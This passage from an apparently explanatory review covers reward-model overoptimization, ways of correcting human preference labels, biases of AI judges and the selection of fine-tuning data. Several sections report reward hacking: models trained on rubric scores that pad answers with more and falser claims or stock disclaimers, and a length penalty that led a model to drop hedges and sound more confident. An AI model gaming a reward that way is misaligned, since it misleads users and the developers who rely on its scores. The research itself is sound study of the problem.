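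Their case is artificial, but raters could make similar errors. A rater may be more impressed by an answer with ten invented statistics than by one with two real ones, and the more invented statistics an answer contains, the more the rater may overrate it. The assertive answers that Hosking and colleagues tested partly fit this pattern, because they contained more errors but crowdworkers noticed fewer.

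### Curves that rise and then fall

Researchers had seen true quality rise and then fall well before they had most of this mathematics. In OpenAI's summarisation project of 2020, Stiennon and colleagues optimised models to different degrees against the same reward model. People judged that the summaries improved at first and then got worse as optimisation increased, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. This evidence about continued optimisation is valuable because it comes from human judgements, not another model's.

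Human judgements were too expensive for OpenAI to map the whole curve, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and watched the gold score. For best-of-n selection, they measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model,

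$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

and, with d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α measures how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors then make them worse. The curve peaks when d = α/2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, where the gold score is 1.25. With 16 answers, d is 1.35 and the gold score is 0.99. The developer would get 79% of the possible gain from about 1% of the answers.

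The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found that a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), describes continued optimisation with reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage in both cases, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely learned anything. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

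If the reward model's errors had all been independent and normally distributed, the gold score could not have fallen. The researchers mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, an effect called extremal Goodhart.

Later experiments found the same pattern with other methods. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) covers both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. It describes a true score that improves at first and then often declines, while the reward model's score almost always keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods of continued optimisation that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and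 may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature that the models exploited.

In the newest test of how much additional labels help, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained small reward models on those labels, then used the small models to choose among n answers per prompt, with n up to 8,192. With the best choice of n, the true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since even if the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

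The pattern held for best-of-n selection, for an idealised version of RLHF, and when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, growth with the logarithm itself fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues also conclude from their theory that a developer should select harder only as the number of comparisons grows. With few labels, the reward model can't distinguish between the very best answers, so drawing more answers adds nothing.

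Neither study with a gold model includes mistakes by human raters. If raters like flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will score it highly too, and the gold score may keep rising as the answers become more flattering. The curves therefore show how much is lost when a reward model imitates its raters imperfectly, but not how much is lost when the raters misjudge helpfulness.

### Choosing a cutoff

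One round of selection is safer than continued optimisation in one respect, because the developer can read every answer before training on it and selection cannot add stranger answers to the batch. But this advantage shrinks if the developer repeats the process. Suppose best-of-16 selection raises the share of answers with a confident tone from 20% to 37%, and the model learns to use that tone at that rate. If the developer then generates new answers and selects again with the same biased scores, the share rises to about 58%.

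A developer can compare several cutoffs before training, such as the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of examples by score. At each cutoff, a program can measure the features that an audit of the labels has flagged, like length or agreement with the user. If a feature rises steeply as the cutoff tightens, that suggests the scores favour it, though the feature could also be a real sign of quality.

To find out whether stricter selection still improves the answers, the developer needs a better judgement than the one that produced the scores. For example, specialists with access to sources could check 50 answers from each selection level without seeing the scores. In the example with rare, large mistakes, they should find that the top 0.2% of answers are worse on average than the top 1%, and the developer could return to the top 1%. If the specialists find no difference in quality between the top 1% and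 the top 10%, the developer should keep the top 10%, which provides ten times as many examples and is less affected by any biases in the scores.

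## Correcting or replacing the labels

Developers who find errors in their labels can correct them or get the judgements from a source other than people. The best fix depends on the kind of error. Adding raters reduces the effect of random mistakes but can't remove a preference for longer responses that all the raters share, while correcting for length leaves the random mistakes in place.

### Repeating and relabelling

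The simplest remedy for random error is to have three people label each pair and take the majority vote. When the first two agree, a third label can't change the result, so the developer can request one only when they disagree. With two-way choices and 73% agreement, 27% of pairs need a third label, so 10,000 pairs require about 22,700 labels instead of 30,000.

Developers can also have an AI model relabel existing data. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 four times to pick the better response in each of Anthropic's pairs. They removed about 5% of the 76,256 training pairs, mostly ones on which GPT-4 chose each response twice. GPT-4 reversed the rater's choice in another 27%. Two small models got slightly better scores from a reward model when trained on the relabelled data than when trained on the original labels.

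Some of these reversals are not corrections. Anthropic asked its raters to choose either the more helpful or the more harmful response, whereas Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally. On one test set of helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 reversed 45% of the labels on which it gave a clear verdict, so it agreed with the raters only slightly more often than chance. The relabelled data record GPT-4's preferences, and a reward model with similar preferences would give high scores to a model trained on them whether or not people found it more helpful.

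Other methods leave the labels alone and change the training. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues adjust the training penalty to allow for the chance that a rater's choice was the wrong way round.

### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a method presented at ICML in 2026, tries to tell them apart without knowing any correct answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first turn each rater's judgement into a vote for answer A, answer B or a tie. They assume that each pair has a true label, t, and that each rater j has some probability C of casting vote v when the true label is t. If π is how common each label is overall, then

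$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,v_j}$$

Suppose two raters who are each right 60% of the time vote for answer A, and a third who is right 90% of the time votes for answer B. Ignoring ties, and assuming each answer was equally likely to be better before the vote, the probability that A is better is proportional to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.036. For B it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.144. B therefore has an 80% chance of being the better answer, although most of the raters chose A.

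Nobody knows the raters' accuracy in advance, so the method estimates it along with the labels. It works out the probable labels from its current estimates of the raters' accuracy, re-estimates their accuracy from those labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. It drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.

The remaining pairs do not all count equally in training. Let P be the share of the vote for A, with ties left out and each rater weighted by reliability. The method calculates a consistency score s, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and turns it into a training weight w:

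$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P) \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\right)$$

With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote has a weight of 0.51, so contested pairs still have considerable influence.

Huang and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These are the win rates on ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4:

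| Training data and model | Before this training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Only the first improvement over plain DPO was statistically significant. On a second benchmark, which corrects for length, RGPO added between 1 and 3 percentage points in all four cases. RGPO's gains were sometimes much larger with another training method, SimPO. But on HelpSteer2, SimPO had cut Llama's ArenaHard win rate to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%, well below the model's starting rate.

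Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping doubtful pairs. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary aggregation. Just removing the pairs that raters said they were least confident about raised Llama's ArenaHard score to 45.2%, which was about half the improvement RGPO produced, but it gained much less on the other benchmark.

The HelpSteer2 results are also weak evidence that the method can identify unreliable people, because the dataset does not record who gave each label. Huang and colleagues treated whoever was listed first for each item as one rater, whoever was listed second as another, and so on. They argue that these composite raters still differ systematically, for example in how high they score.

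### When the consensus is wrong

RGPO can only measure a rater's reliability against the other raters. Suppose five raters label 1,000 pairs. On 800 of these, each rater picks the better answer 95% of the time. The other 200 pairs each contain a false claim stated confidently. Four of the raters don't check it and pick the worse answer 90% of the time, while the fifth looks it up and picks the better answer 95% of the time.

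The fifth rater is right on 95% of all pairs and the others on about 78%. But an algorithm given only the votes will usually treat the majority's choice as correct, so it will estimate the fifth rater's reliability at roughly 78% and the others' at about 95%. Weighting the votes by these estimates gives the only person who checked the facts less influence than before.

Some raters consistently prefer paragraphs to bullet points, and if most others prefer bullet points, the same calculation will treat the minority's taste as error. Huang and colleagues say that their "true" label is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer, but it is still the training target.

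*RE-PO* (2025) describes a related method that also uses the language model's own predictions to judge which labels to trust. The paper acknowledges that the method could assign high confidence to wrong labels if the model starts out badly misaligned.

A developer can reduce these risks by testing raters on some pairs with known answers, such as pairs with planted errors, and estimating their reliability from the results. For matters of taste, Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend keeping every rater's labels so that a reward model can learn the range of preferences. They also suggest measuring how much worse off a minority group is than it would be with a model trained for it. When raters disagree because they interpret the question differently, Ghafouri and colleagues would reword it.

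### Correcting a known bias

If an audit shows that labels favour length, a developer can discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. But when Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT's comparisons this way, a reward model trained on the remaining pairs did little better than guessing.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead estimates how the reward varies with length and corrects for it. The corrected reward model was about as accurate when the shorter answer was better as when the longer one was. It matched somewhat fewer of the original labels overall, as would be expected if some of those labels were based on length. Other methods give the reward model two outputs, train one to correlate with length and the other not to, and use only the second.

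Bharadwaj and colleagues report the most detailed results here for several biases at once. They found that reward models favoured vague, wordy and jargon-filled answers more than people did. To correct this, they created new training pairs by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, for example by replacing "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". They labelled the exaggerated answer in each pair as the worse one and trained the reward model further on these pairs together with existing preference data.

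| Measure, averaged over the features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the human majority | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Gap between how often the model and people chose the exaggerated version | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |

Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The method halved the bias, but the reward model still disagreed with people on almost a third of the pairs. It also trains the model to rate the exaggerated version as worse every time, so a developer should use it only for features that people don't value. Using it against lists would probably make the model less accurate, because people tend to like lists.

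Correctness needs a separate check, because adjusting for style does not reveal false claims. If a developer adds a correctness score to a helpfulness score, a charming answer with a serious error can still score well. It is safer to discard answers that fail a fact check and then choose among the rest by helpfulness. The fact check should be done by a tool or by someone other than the helpfulness rater, since raters who dislike an answer tend to find more errors in it. Developers can also penalise answers that agree with a user's false beliefs.

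### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a length penalty of 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The last two changes did not appear without the penalty. The model may have learned to drop qualifications such as "I'm not certain, but" because this shortens its answers.

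Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected. A corrected reward model may rank ordinary answers well and still give high scores to undesirable ones once a language model optimises against it. They examined 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone. The improvements in the table above also come from fixed pairs, so they do not rule out that one bias replaced another.

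They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models, or to select from their answers, and then checking whether the answers change in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

### How well AI judges agree with people

A developer can replace human labels by having an AI model compare or score the answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the model does this using written principles, and its choices replace human labels on harmlessness. People still decide the principles, but they no longer read each answer.

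Principles such as "choose the more helpful and honest answer" leave the judge to decide how much each quality matters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which response had more of an attribute, but only 64% of the time when the attribute was factual accuracy. They chose different winners partly because they weighted the attributes differently. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

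*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest broad comparison of AI judges with people. Experienced annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of twelve AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of their labels. Always giving the most common label would have matched 66.0%, because people called most pairs a tie on truthfulness and safety. The judges tended to pick a winner instead. They date from 2025 or earlier, so current models might do better. Only one annotator labelled each pair before a review, so some of the disagreement could be human error.

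Combining judges did not help, because they made many of the same mistakes. A majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone. The five agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed.

A judge's explanation is not a reliable check on its verdict either. When the verdict differed from the human label, the explanation still supported the verdict in 87% of the cases human readers checked. A developer who reads only the explanation could easily find it convincing.

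### How well AI judges identify correct answers

AI judges do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge with a reference answer matched human labels of correctness on 92.67% of 300 items. Judges also do better on clear cases than on ambiguous ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges were right about 96% of the time when classifying the accuracy of answers, but only 62% to 66% of the time on ambiguous items, depending on how detailed the instructions were. Telling the judges to reason less made almost no difference.

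The difficulty remains with a stronger model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 picked the best of four answers on 75 of 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a harder version of the earlier test. Judges with similar overall scores can also have very different weaknesses. A second judge scored 73, but the two differed greatly in how easily a more elaborate style misled them.

### Biases that AI judges share with raters

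Like human raters, AI judges tend to favour longer responses. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, AI judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. For judgements of overall quality, the gap between AI judges and people grew to 9 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not explain the whole gap.

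Many judges also favour whichever response comes first. On average, they chose whichever response came first in both orders 15% of the time and whichever came second in both orders 4% of the time, though the strongest judges showed almost no such bias. The bias can be much worse when judges can't declare a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that without that option, swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie, but this doubles the number of calls to the judge.

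Judges can also favour their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve combinations of judge and related model, and in nine the judge favoured the related model's responses by 5 to 11 percentage points. A fair measure of this bias has to account for the fact that the model's answers may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests judges on medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give it. If the others rank it third and the model ranks it first, the two-place difference suggests self-preference.

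This bias is a particular problem when a developer uses one model both to write training answers and to select them. Selection will then favour the model's existing style, much as human raters may favour a familiar style. Using a judge from another model family reduces that risk, but both models may still have learned the same preferences from similar data.

### Validating a judge against doubtful labels

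Developers usually validate an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, five experts relabelled a sample of the judges' decisions without seeing the judges' labels. The judges agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Such agreement is good evidence that a judge is accurate if the experts can recognise the right answer, but much weaker evidence if the judge is compared with ordinary raters whose labels it is supposed to improve on.

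Suppose raters label 1,000 pairs and pick the worse answer in 100 of them because it sounds confident. One AI judge makes the same mistakes, so it matches all 1,000 labels. Another always picks the better answer, so it matches only 900. A developer who selects the judge that agrees most often with the raters will choose the first, even though it is wrong on 100 pairs.

Adapting a judge to human labels has the same problem. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons of attributes but learned new weights for them from reference labels, some from people and some from AI models or benchmarks. Average agreement with labels held back for testing rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and it rose for all 21 judges. But in one dataset, the preferred responses tended to be wordier. If that reflects a bias, the new weights will reproduce it and agreement will still rise.

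To find out whether a judge is more accurate than the raters, a developer has to test both on pairs where the correct answer is established independently, such as by a verified calculation, a planted error or a specialist with access to the sources. This does not work for matters of taste, where the judge is meant to predict human preference.

### Rubrics

Rubrics break a judgement into smaller questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an AI verifier checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria specific to the prompt. The answer's score is the total weight of the desirable criteria it meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

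A rubric for the two earlier answers about a child's fever might give 3 points each for recommending fluids, explaining how to space doses, and listing the symptoms that call for a doctor, and 1 point for not suggesting aspirin. Answer A, which includes the dangerous advice, would score 9 out of 10. Answer B, which is brief and safe, would score 4. Raising the weight on aspirin from 1 to 9 would put B ahead, with 12 points out of 18 to A's 9, but only because someone thought to include aspirin in the rubric.

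Mahmoud and colleagues studied models trained on such scores, using a panel of three stronger AI judges to check the verifier's decisions. With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the medical model's reward rose sharply but the panel's score soon levelled off. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger verifier, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

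Both verifiers made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer had not made, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a simple test for this, which is to delete the passage that should earn the credit and grade the answer again. The answer sometimes still received the credit.

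A better verifier doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the stronger verifier, judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while the same kind of judges without rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can also satisfy safety criteria by adding standard disclaimers.

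Other AI judges ruled against the trained model, so the result could reflect their own biases. But a general preference for longer answers is an unlikely explanation, because it would have favoured the trained model. The experiment can't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) focuses on repairing rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* on revising them as the model's mistakes appear. All three defences still depend on someone or something recognising what the rubric left out.

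### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace both the rater and the AI judge. It can compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run code against a set of tests. A confident tone does not affect its scores, and it can check millions of answers.

But the program checks only what someone specified. A correct result can come with an explanation that nobody can follow, and code can pass a few simple tests and still be wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work in which models improved substantially even when the rewards were spurious, so a model's improvement doesn't prove that the check was sound.

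### Which judgements to leave to people

The case for replacing raters is strongest where an answer is right or wrong and raters often can't tell which. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' study, non-experts did worse than a small AI model on most of the specialised and long tasks. For such work, an automatic check or a well-tested AI judge is likely to produce better labels than a general pool of raters. Cost is another reason to replace them. Mikhailov and colleagues paid their annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each comparison on five criteria took about 12 minutes, so it cost about $5 before review.

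Taste is different because it has no correct answer. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a user whose lamps have been stolen asks how the assistant thinks they felt. One response makes the expected pun ("de-lighted") and the other offers sympathy. All seven human raters agreed on which was funnier and which was kinder. Four preferred the sympathy, two preferred the pun and one had no preference, while the AI judges favoured the pun by 13 to 8. Seven people are too few to establish what users in general want, and adding more AI judges wouldn't establish it either.

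Questions of value also need people, because an AI judge gets its preferences from earlier human labels, a developer's principles or another model. Using an AI judge only makes it harder to see whose values were chosen. Open-ended work often involves questions of both value and fact, so it makes sense to divide the task. For example, a program or specialist can check the facts in a business plan while people decide whether its tone suits the audience.

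Human labels are also valuable in languages where judges have been tested less. In Yoruba, three of Mikhailov and colleagues' judges matched only 6% of the human labels on safety, because they almost always picked a winner where people saw a tie.

A developer doesn't need many human labels to adjust a judge to people's tastes. With 256 labels from each dataset, Cao and colleagues' reweighting beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four judges they compared. Developers can therefore spend the labelling budget on fewer, more careful judgements.

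| Remedy | Fault addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three raters | Independent slips | Agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77% in OpenAI's summarisation data | About 2.3 labels per pair at 73% agreement |
| Relabelling by an AI model | Slips and unusable pairs | Slightly higher reward scores (Liu and colleagues) | Four AI calls per pair; imports the model's preferences |
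| Weighting raters by reliability | Careless raters | Mostly small gains, judged by AI (Huang and colleagues) | Several labels per pair; can silence a minority |
| Training pairs that exaggerate a feature | Known bias of style | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Rewriting and retraining; may overcorrect |
| Length penalty | Excessive length | Shorter answers, but more confidence and less accuracy (Lamparth and colleagues) | Cheap to add; needs checks for other biases |
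| AI judge | Cost, and errors raters can't spot | Best judge matched 68.8% of human labels (Mikhailov and colleagues) | Two calls per pair to control for order, plus independent validation |
| Reweighting a judge's attributes | Priorities that differ from people's | Agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0% (Cao and colleagues) | A few hundred labels per dataset; 174 calls per pair for all 87 attributes |
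| Rubric with an AI verifier | Vague overall judgements | More complete but less accurate medical answers (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Writing criteria for each prompt and a strong verifier |
| Automatic check | Errors with a verifiable answer | Effective in mathematics and coding (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Reference answers or thorough tests; misses clarity and tone |

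## Testing the model trained on the selected data

Correcting the labels is worthwhile only if it leads to a better model. A developer can easily misjudge whether the model has improved by testing it with the same kind of judge that chose the data, as OpenAI did when it used users' ratings both to train and to test its GPT-4o update.

Comparing the model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers shows how much the selection contributed. Testing it on a measure that the original judges had no part in, such as the share of factual questions answered correctly, shows whether it improved or only came to match the judges' preferences better. AI models did much of the judging in the early experiments on choosing supervised fine-tuning data.

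### Curated and filtered examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing dataset. They chose answers partly by readers' votes, taking a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to its question and had a score of at least 10.

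Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

So training on 1,000 examples can work well, but this comparison doesn't show that careful selection was the reason, because the two datasets came from different sources. Zhou and colleagues tested selection separately by training smaller models on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without their filters. The model trained on filtered answers scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness on a six-point scale. This is close to a direct test of human-rated data, but ChatGPT gave the scores. The filters also removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters, so the filtered answers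 differed in length and style as well as votes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used an AI's ratings instead of readers' votes to select data. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, and the researchers trained a model on the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 rated this model above both one trained on all the data and one trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared it with the full-data model on 160 prompts, and by majority vote it won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times. They did not judge the model trained on random examples.

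On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the larger version of the model scored 45.0% with random examples, 46.1% with filtered ones and 47.9% with all the data. The judges' preferences would not have shown this advantage of using all the data.

### Taking the longest answers

Two papers from early 2024 reported results from ignoring quality scores and training on the longest answers. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) had GPT-4 compare models trained on 1,000 examples each. A model's winning score is 1 plus the difference between its wins and losses as a share of all prompts, so 1 is a draw and 2 means winning on every prompt. Against a model trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, the model trained on the 1,000 highest-rated scored 1.10 and the model trained on the 1,000 longest scored 1.46. On Dolly, a dataset written by people, the highest-rated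 examples gave a score of 0.98, no better than random, and the longest gave 1.28.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found that a model trained on the longest answers could compete with one trained on hand-picked answers. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers in 46.3% of comparisons, and the model trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples in 28.3%. The advantage disappeared with a larger base model. ChatGPT had given most of these long answers only 3.5 out of 5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them.

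Since AI judges tend to favour longer answers, both papers checked whether this bias explained the result. Shen read 50 comparisons that the longest-answer model had won against the full-data model, and found only four in which GPT-4 had chosen a worse answer because it was more detailed. In 33 others, the two answers did the task about equally well, and Shen agreed with GPT-4 that the extra detail was helpful. Zhao and colleagues asked people to ignore length and collected 425 preferences, 71% of which favoured the longest-answer model. They compared it only with a model trained on all of Alpaca, so these preferences don't show that selecting long answers works better than AlpaGasus's or LIMA's selection.

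Shen's better evidence comes from seven benchmarks with known answers. The model trained on the longest answers averaged 49.9, compared with 48.1 for the model trained on the highest-rated examples and 47.9 for the one trained on random examples. At least for Alpaca, length seems to have been a better guide than ChatGPT's ratings. Part of the reason may be that 1,000 long answers contain more text to learn from than 1,000 ordinary ones.

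### How these results have held up

Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, repeated the comparison between LIMA and the longest answers under 16 combinations of training settings, with GPT-4o as the judge. Which dataset won depended on the settings, though the longest answers were arguably better under the best settings they tried. Many studies had passed through their 1,000 examples only three times, although 15 passes gave much better models.

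In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on pools of about 1 million and 440,000 examples. None was significantly better than random selection on benchmarks with checkable answers.

One of the six methods favours examples whose answers are hard for a model to predict even when it is given the prompt. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) tested this method earlier, and human evaluators preferred a model trained on the selected 5% of a dataset to one trained on a random 5%, by 58 wins to 19 with 23 ties. But in the larger of Xia and colleagues' pools, the method did worse than all five random draws. None of the six methods used ratings from people or from a stronger AI model, so these results don't show that such ratings are useless.

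Xia and colleagues also tried picking the longest examples within groups of similar ones. Trained on examples picked this way from the larger pool, Llama 3 8B averaged 56.2, above the best random draw (54.0). Qwen2-7B scored 58.2, within the range of its random draws. Results on reasoning are similarly mixed. *s1* (2025) compares sets of 1,000 worked solutions to difficult problems. On graduate-level science questions, the model trained on the longest solutions scored 59.6%, against 52.0% for random ones and 57.6% for a curated set. On a mathematics test, the longest solutions did no better than random ones (90.4% and 90.6%), and the curated set reached 93.0%.

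A fairer test of length gives each model the same amount of text. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, did this in 48 short training runs, with only one per condition. The best predictor of training value was the length of the answer relative to its prompt, perhaps because a model learns mainly from the answer. The benefit was clear in how well the models predicted unseen answers, but much less clear in an AI judge's scores.

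Three experiments from the second half of 2026 gave very different results for filtering:

| Experiment | Selected data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), best-structured quarter of reasoning examples | 69.5 | 69.0 with a random quarter, 69.5 with all the data |
| *ZGCM-1* (2026), strictest quality filter | 68.8 | 67.8 with minimal filtering |
| *3DCodeFactory* (2026), records of agents' work that passed a rubric | 70.1 | 63.9 with random unfiltered records |

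In the first, the researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points. The results behind the ZGCM-1 average varied widely between tests. The score on one reasoning benchmark rose by 10.1 points, while the score on one coding benchmark fell by 6.2. Without that reasoning benchmark, the strict filter would have lowered the average by about 0.8 points.

Selection clearly worked in *3DCodeFactory*, perhaps because it removed plainly failed work. In a blind human check, about 87% of the records the filter rejected were defective, and the filter rejected 91% of all defective records. Selection probably helps less when most of the pool is already adequate. *Rethinking Data Selection* (November 2026) reports that choosing examples by difficulty was often worse than choosing at random.

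None of these 2026 experiments selected data by human ratings of helpfulness. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) ran a related test on preference pairs, replacing Anthropic's human labels with the predictions of a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activity. In a small human evaluation, the model trained on the predicted labels won 76.2% of the time against one trained on 50,000 original labels. But with DPO as the training method, the original labels produced the better model, so the result depended on how the model was trained, as in Moon and colleagues' experiments.

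Automatic scores and human ratings can also differ on which filter is best. In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024), two filters scored best on automatic measures. Human judges rated the model trained with one of them better than the baselines on almost every question, but they rated the model trained with the other no better, or even worse, on several. Selection research still often relies on AI judges. For example, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (April 2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge comparisons on the five sets of prompts that Shen used in 2024.

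### Style without accuracy

Human judgements are not a sufficient test either. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers, then asked about 70 crowdworkers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The crowdworkers rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

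The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13% of the time, and the fully trained model 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

Some of the decline may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and the models had learned to answer conversationally. But their scores also did not improve on tests of general knowledge or coding. Training the 13-billion-parameter model instead on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers raised its score on Natural Questions to 27%, so fine-tuning can improve accuracy on a task that the data cover well.

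These results fit Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis in the LIMA paper that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. If so, a small set of well-chosen answers could greatly increase raters' approval without increasing the model's knowledge.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

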